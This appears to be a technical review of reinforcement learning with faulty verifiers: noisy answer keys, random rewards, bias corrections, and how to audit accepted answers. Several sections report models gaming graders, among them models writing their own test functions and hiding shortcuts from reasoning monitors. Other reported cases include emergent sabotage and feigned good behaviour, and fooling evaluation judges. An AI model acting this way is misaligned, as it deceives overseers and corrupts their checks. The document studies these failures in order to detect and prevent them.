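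Weak test suites gave a similar result in Zhang's experiment, where wrong programs earned rewards but did not become more common. This fits the theory, since J for these suites was well above zero. But the theory also predicts that wrong programs slowly disappear, and that happened in only one of three model families. A likely reason is that a test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors are not random.

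Wrong answer keys do more damage. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the keys. They started from a set that earlier researchers had labelled entirely incorrect, and found that 16.4% of its answers were right, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. Earlier claims that models learn well from wrong keys rested partly on these correct answers.

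Zhu and Kang trained a model on 12,769 problems with wrong answer keys. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with training on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. This was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. The model earned more than twice as much reward from the wrong keys as from the correct ones, because the wrong keys matched mistakes it already tended to make.

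Random keys did even more harm than keys taken from the model's own mistakes, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. J predicts the opposite order. A random number almost never matches any answer, so J is close to zero and the policy should only drift. A key taken from the model's mistakes rewards a wrong answer and rejects the right one, so J is negative and accuracy should collapse. One possible explanation is that the model's mistakes come with coherent working that is useful on other problems. With random keys, the rare match happens by chance, and in a group of 16, GRPO gives a single rewarded answer an advantage of +3.87.

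Human mistakes in answer keys had similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, a set of tasks in which a model turns a question into a database query, and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the corrected version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the original.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates and the errors are random, a formula can remove the bias. Cai and colleagues call one version the backward correction. It replaces the verifier's reward *r* with

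$$\frac{r-\text{false positive rate}}{J}$$

For the judge with a J of 0.502, an accepted answer now gets a reward of 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. The judge accepts 83.8% of correct answers, so the average reward for a correct answer is 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67, which is 1. The average for a wrong answer is 0. Individual rewards become noisier, and the noise grows as J shrinks, because the formula divides by J.

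Developers have to apply the correction after GRPO has normalised the rewards, because normalisation would otherwise undo both the subtraction and the division.

Cai and colleagues' other version, the forward correction, needs only the false negative rate. A developer can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small model. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 with injected format-based false negatives, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics by estimating the error rates of existing reward models. The forward correction failed on the wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang built, even when they supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested either version against a false positive that the policy can trigger.

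No such method can find the verifier's errors without information from outside the verifier, such as audits. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of a training run, with every prompt, answer and verdict, looks the same whether the accepted answers are all correct or some are wrong. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with a perfect one at every tenth step, the plateaus mostly disappeared. Preventing collapse required a perfect verifier at every other step, and even then the policy kept using the trigger in most cases.

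Repairing a known fault in a verifier helps, but others may remain. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that wrongly approved certain short outputs, mostly empty ones. This fault made 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapse. Training the judge further on examples of the fault prevented these collapses, but a new search found other inputs that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time.

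### How far the evidence reaches

Gupta and Joshi draw the same conclusion from 58 studies. Random errors mostly delay learning, false positives that the policy can trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and other systematic errors either have limited effects or gradually reduce accuracy. This explains much of the apparent conflict between findings that imperfect verifiers are good enough and findings that noisy data is destructive, since the studies tested different kinds of error. The error rate still matters within each kind. In one study Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

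The conclusion is well supported only for a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several central results come from a single training run. Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of effects because the setups differ too much to compare their size. They found no training studies of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks, and no theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors.

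### The dispute over random rewards

The reliance on Qwen matters because these models can improve even when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

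Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. Random rewards push every answer up and down equally often, so without clipping they would change nothing on average. Clipping restricts increases for unlikely words more than for likely ones. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 2% stops gaining at 2.4%, but a word at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Over many steps, this favours what the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which is associated with correct answers.

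Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model had seen the benchmark before. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards may therefore only help the model recall answers it has memorised. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, random rewards brought little or no improvement, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

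The third explanation is that a model gains from poor rewards on any task it is already good at. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that a Qwen model and a Llama model both improved with random rewards on some logic tasks that suited them, but not on harder ones. Llama also did not improve in mathematics, where it is weaker. In *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also found gains outside the Qwen family and calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to explain them.

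Lv and colleagues' results also point to existing ability. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking any answers, and it reached 70.2% on MATH-500 before declining. But MATH-500 is the benchmark that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could partly recite, so this result doesn't show whether the model relied on ability or memory.

Contamination is the best-supported explanation for the large gain on MATH-500, since the gain shrank on newer problems. It can't explain the results on the logic tasks if those were new to the models. The studies also used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute remains open. A developer can still keep the dispute from undermining an experiment by training a second model on random rewards, including a model from another family in the comparison, and testing on problems written after the models were trained. If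 random rewards do nearly as well as the verifier, the experiment provides little evidence about the verifier.

### What gaming a grader may teach beyond the task

Verifier errors can also affect a model's behaviour beyond the task it is trained on. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to game graders, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such gaming. The model learned to game them. It also began to feign good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage in situations unrelated to those tasks.

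Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that gaming the grader was acceptable worked better. It still gamed the tasks but did not develop the other bad behaviour. The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and gave the model the knowledge to exploit them, so the experiment shows that gaming can lead to other bad behaviour but doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

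Gaming can also pass from one model to another through training data. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from another model's worked solutions, of which only 1.2% gamed the test. Two of the six began gaming within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Removing the solutions that had failed the real task prevented this.

A policy may learn to find out what its grader rewards, which is more general than learning a particular trick. Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often chose the behavior they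 had been taught the grader rewarded.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical account of why such traits spread. With the same amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If this is right, adding more kinds of task will not by itself prevent reward seeking, even if it makes each trick less useful.

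Punishing a model for mentioning shortcuts can make them harder to find. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the run by the reasoning alone would therefore have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes while it reasons.

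## Auditing the answers that pass

During training, a developer can see what share of answers the verifier accepts. That share includes false positives as well as correct answers, so it can rise because the policy solves more problems or because more of its wrong answers pass. Moya and colleagues trained the same small model in two ways. The verifier ended up accepting 99.4% of answers from one version, which was right 2.2% of the time, and 99.5% from the other, which was right 95.2% of the time.

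The training logs contain much more than the reward, such as the answers and how quickly performance on each problem improved. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete log can't guarantee a monitor will notice the difference.

### Two truths that fit one record

Suppose a verifier accepts 1,000 answers during a run, and all of them are correct. Now suppose that in a second run 300 of the same answers are wrong, but the starting model, prompts, verifier and random numbers are the same. At the first step of both runs, the policy writes the same answers and the verifier applies the same test, so the verdicts and the model update are the same. The second step then starts from the same model, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The two runs therefore leave identical records, including every probability and gradient.

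A monitor that reads only the record must therefore give the same result for both runs. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the first run, and if it doesn't, it misses 300 errors in the second. Randomizing the alarm doesn't help, since a monitor that catches the errors in the second run 80% of the time also raises a false alarm in the first 80% of the time. A longer log from the same verifier doesn't help either.

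A monitor can know that some accepted answers are wrong without knowing which ones. The record would look the same if the 300 wrong answers were correct and the other 700 were wrong, so any verdict the monitor gives on a particular answer is mistaken in one of these two cases.

The same swap limits what a developer can do about the errors, because any adjustment based only on the record changes the policy in the same way in both cases. If the adjustment makes the group of 300 answers less common, it removes errors in one case and correct answers in the other. A drift penalty, which measures the policy's average divergence from the starting model, has the same limitation. If that divergence is 0.02, the probability of a false positive can have changed by at most 10 percentage points, but it may have gone up or down.

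### What outside knowledge changes

The proof assumes that the verifier, the prompts and the definition of correctness stay fixed, and that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Allowing false negatives does not make detection easier, because it only adds possibilities that fit the record.

The proof also treats every assignment of "correct" and "wrong" to the accepted answers as possible, but people usually know something about the task. For example, an empty answer to a mathematics problem can't be correct, so a monitor that looks for empty answers can find real errors. A monitor can therefore work, but it needs some information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. An audit provides this information one answer at a time, and each label rules out every assignment that disagrees with it.

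### How to run an audit

1. Sample from the current policy, and include both accepted and rejected answers. Give every answer some chance of selection, because an audit can't detect errors in a group that it never samples. Old samples can mislead. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that works without an answer key, in which the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger.

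2. Take only one answer per question where possible. Verifier errors tend to occur together within a group, and Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 for groups of eight. With that correlation, 200 answers from 25 complete groups give about as much information as 42 independent answers.

3. Divide the sample by task and difficulty. In the study of the verifier without an answer key, it rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

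4. Hide the verifier's verdicts and mix the accepted and rejected answers. Auditors who know that an answer has passed may check it less carefully.

5. Send every disagreement between the auditor and the verifier to a second expert, who should also not know which of them said what. Choosing experts and measuring their agreement works as it does for answer keys.

6. Repair the checker, then draw a new sample. Testing the repair on the old sample would show only that it fixes the errors already found.

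If an audit deliberately oversamples hard questions, the developer has to correct for this when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose that 90% of accepted answers are to easy questions and 10% are to hard ones. An audit of 100 answers from each group finds 2 errors among the easy ones and 20 among the hard ones. Pooling them gives 22 errors in 200, or 11%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of accepted answers gives the correct estimate, 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

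### How many answers to check

An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If a fraction *p* of accepted answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Accepted answers checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the share that is wrong |
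|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger samples the limit is close to 3/*n*, so making it ten times tighter takes ten times as many checks.

If the audit does find errors, the developer needs a range. Suppose that 12 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, so the observed share $\hat p$ is 6%. The Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions, is

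$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives about 3.5% to 10%. An audit of this size can tell a verifier that is nearly always right from one that is often wrong, but it can't tell whether a repair has reduced the share of errors from 6% to 5%.

The range also applies only to the policy that wrote the answers. An error that affects under 1% of accepted answers today may affect most of them after a few hundred more training steps if the policy can learn to trigger it.

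### Why to check rejected answers too

The 6% in this example is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It does not show how many correct answers the verifier rejected, because none of those are in the sample. To estimate this, suppose that the policy wrote 10,000 answers, of which the verifier accepted 6,000. A second audit finds that 20 of 200 rejected answers are correct. Scaling both audits up gives these estimates:

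| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5,640 | 400 | 6,040 |
| Wrong | 360 | 3,600 | 3,960 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate is 400/6,040, or 6.6%. If half of the rejected answers had been correct, it would have been 26%, but the audit of accepted answers would have given the same results. The false positive rate, 360/3,960 or 9.1%, also depends on the rejected answers, because it is a share of all wrong answers.

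The verifier misjudged about 760 answers, but its acceptance rate of 60% is almost the same as the true accuracy of 60.4% because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Training still rewards the 360 wrong answers it accepted and counts the 400 correct answers it rejected as failures.

### Using the labels to correct training

Audit labels can also change what the policy learns. Moya and colleagues propose a correction that adjusts the model's parameters to make each false positive found by the audit less likely. If the audit covers a random quarter of accepted answers, each error it finds counts four times to account for errors among the unchecked answers. On average, this gives the same adjustment as checking every accepted answer, but the adjustment from any single batch can be far from that average.

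Correct and wrong answers often share features such as format and vocabulary, so making one less likely can also make the other less likely. For example, a hypothetical model might have two parameters. A small increase in the first makes both correct answers and false positives more likely, at a rate of 3 each. A small increase in the second makes false positives more likely and correct answers less likely, at a rate of 1 each. The gradient is then (3, −1) for correct answers, (3, 1) for false positives and (6, 0) for all accepted answers together.

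The direct correction for false positives is a step in the direction (−3, −1). Projected audit correction first removes the part of that step that would change total acceptance, leaving (0, −1). The table shows the effect of each correction on its own.

| Correction | Correct answers | False positives | All accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, (−3, −1) | −8 | −10 | −18 |
| Projected, (0, −1) | +1 | −1 | 0 |

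The direct correction removes almost as many correct answers as false positives. The projected one leaves total acceptance unchanged, so every false positive it removes makes way for a correct answer. In general, if *g* is the gradient of acceptance and *h* the gradient of false positives, the projected correction is

$$-\lambda\left(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

where λ sets its strength. Ordinary training continues at the same time and may be making false positives more common, so λ has to be large enough to outweigh it. The projection is also exact only for very small steps and a perfectly known *g*.

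### The digit-replacement experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on an artificial task. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing digits, such as 1 → 21 and 2 → 12, and six digits to convert. Under that rule, 121221 becomes 211221121221, but the verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. The prompt also includes a hint in which the last two digits are right and the rest contain mistakes. A model that copies the hint therefore always earns the reward for a wrong answer.

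The researchers first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with 320 answers in total. The table shows averages over five runs on new combinations of rules and digits.

| Training | Accepted answers checked | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
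| Projected correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Projected correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Direct correction | all | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Direct correction | half | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Direct correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Checking a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 labels per run with the projected correction, compared with 293 for checking them all. The improvement came mainly from the labels, not the projection. The direct correction ended slightly ahead at every audit rate, although the projected one improved faster. After five rounds with every accepted answer checked, accuracy on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

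These results come from nearly ideal conditions. A program calculated the labels, so they were all correct. The researchers had taught the model to copy the hint before reinforcement learning began, and there was one obvious way to cheat. The experiment shows that a few dozen correct labels can reverse this kind of failure, but not how many a developer would need for medical answers or large software projects.

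### Where to spend a limited number of checks

A random audit gives a fair estimate of the error rate, but it may not be the best way to stop the policy from exploiting errors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, using programming problems with a faulty grader. A model could pass by writing its own test function, which the grader ran in place of the real tests. The researchers used the real test suite as the stronger check. They started training from a version of Qwen3-4B that already produced false positives in about a quarter of all its answers.

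They audited the groups with the fewest accepted answers first. GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of 1.68 when 4 of the 16 answers in a group are accepted, but only 0.56 when 12 are. (These values use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one used earlier.) An undetected false positive therefore does the most harm in groups where few answers pass, and these groups also need fewer checks.

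The reward for a detected false positive matters just as much. In this task, an accepted answer received 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. Li and colleagues gave a detected false positive −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it. In a group with four false positives and twelve ordinary failures, this exactly reverses the advantages, so each false positive goes from +1.68 to −1.68. If detected false positives received 0.5 instead, all 16 answers would have the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

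The table shows how common false positives were in the last ten of 40 training steps. Ranges cover three runs, and single values come from one run unless marked.

| Accepted answers checked | Reward when detected | False positives among all answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.4% |
| A third, chosen one by one at random | −2.5 | 45.6% to 55.8% |
| A third, in random groups | −2.5 | 36.3% to 51.7% |
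| A third, in the groups with the fewest accepted answers | −2.5 | 0% to 0.2% |
| Eight groups per step with the fewest accepted answers | 0.5 | 46.4% |
| All | 0.5 | 1.4% to 21.1% |
| All | −2.5 | 0% (three runs) |

Audits worked only when they were targeted and combined with the lower reward. Targeted audits took about half as many checks as audits of random groups, roughly 1,350 per run instead of 2,580. The number of checks was set as a share of accepted answers, so it fell as false positives disappeared.

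Auditing 20% of accepted answers was enough to control false positives in both runs, but with 10%, they still made up 40% to 45% of answers at the end. A much harsher reward of −11.5 suppressed them for about 15 steps before they returned. Multiplying the effect of each audited group by 3.1 did make 10% enough in the one run that tested it.

Targeted audits stopped the false positives, but the share of correct answers was about the same as with random audits. With random group audits, 84% to 95% of answers, including nearly all the correct ones, contained a test function the model had written itself, compared with less than 0.4% with targeted audits. An auditor should therefore also record how an answer passed, since a policy that cheats on problems it can solve will probably cheat on those it can't.

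The second task was an arithmetic puzzle that the model could pass by changing the target number. Li and colleagues compared targeted audits with two methods that count each detected error several times to make up for those the audit missed, as the correction of Moya and colleagues does. Both methods nearly eliminated false positives, but models trained with them scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on new problems than models trained with targeted audits. Targeted audits gave accuracy within about two points of checking every accepted answer, with 28% as many checks. Since the two methods that count errors several times approximate a full audit on average, Li and colleagues attribute their lower accuracy to noise in the estimates and to how the methods allocated their checks.

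They also tried projected audit correction on this puzzle. The original version ruined the policy in a single step, so they adapted it to their training algorithm. False positives started at about a quarter of answers, then rose to 64.8% with the projection and fell to 15.2% without it. This was one run of a modified method, so it doesn't refute the theory, but it shows that the success with digit replacement does not automatically carry over.

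Targeted audits give a poor estimate of the error rate because they focus on answers where errors are likely to matter most. In the first five steps of the programming task, 55% to 63% of the targeted checks found a false positive, compared with 44% to 46% of the checks on random groups. A developer who uses targeted audits for training needs a separate random sample to measure progress.

### Switching to a perfect verifier now and then

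Another option is to check every answer with a trusted verifier, but only at some training steps. Egashira and colleagues trained for 500 steps, with 256 answers per step. Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step repaired most plateaus, which requires 12,800 trusted checks in a run of this size. Preventing collapse took a perfect verifier at every other step, or 64,000 checks.

Where the policy kept the trigger, it learned to combine the trigger with sound reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so from then on the policy learned only from the steps with the trusted verifier. This stopped the collapse but made the faulty verifier useless.

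### Labels that the model makes itself

Some developers train without an answer key by asking the policy the same question several times and using its most common answer as the label. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one such run, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. If eight attempts produce two identical wrong answers and six other wrong answers, the label is wrong, but the other six still correctly get no reward.

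This protection disappears as the answers become more alike. If seven of the eight attempts give the same wrong answer and one is right, all eight rewards are wrong. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The method can still help on small sets of problems. For example, it raised one model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 12.9% to 40.2%.

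A few outside checks can make this kind of training much more stable. JURY-RL, the pipeline that translates answers into Lean, tries to prove the most common answer before using it as the label. Gupta and Joshi report that one model trained this way averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when training used the true answers. The pipeline achieved this even though it also accepts some wrong answers.

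Li and colleagues cite another study in which true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. According to Li and colleagues, the careful method selects problems where the true label would change the advantages most. This agrees with their own finding that the choice of what to check can matter more than the number of checks.

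A weak check can help or hurt, depending on how a developer uses it. Gupta and Joshi describe a tool-based verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39%. Giving extra weight to the answers it accepted improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the answers it rejected made the results worse.

### Costs and auditors' mistakes

The stronger checks in these experiments were programs, and Li and colleagues note that theirs could easily have checked every answer. But at ten minutes per answer, an expert would need 50 hours to audit 300 answers and 225 hours to do the 1,350 checks in one targeted run. The training methods also need each label before the next update, so waiting for experts would delay the run. For most tasks that need human judgement, it is more practical to audit at fixed points and repair the verifier between audits.

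Auditors' mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose 2% of accepted answers are wrong, and an auditor catches 90% of them but marks 3% of the correct answers as wrong. The auditor reports an error rate of 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 4.7%, and 62% of the answers reported as wrong are actually correct. A second review of every reported error removes most of these false alarms, but it can't recover the errors that the auditor missed. If an auditor who misses 30% of wrong answers finds none in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 1.4%, instead of the 1% it would be if the auditor missed none.

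These calculations fail if the auditor and the verifier accept the same wrong answers. Adding more model judges may not solve this, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Training on the audit labels can also teach the policy to exploit the auditor. Li and colleagues warn that a strong verifier with blind spots would push the policy towards those blind spots, though they did not test such a verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to fool the more trusted judge that researchers used for evaluation, winning 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons it judged. A developer who trains on one auditor's labels should have a different auditor, whose labels never enter training, check the final model.
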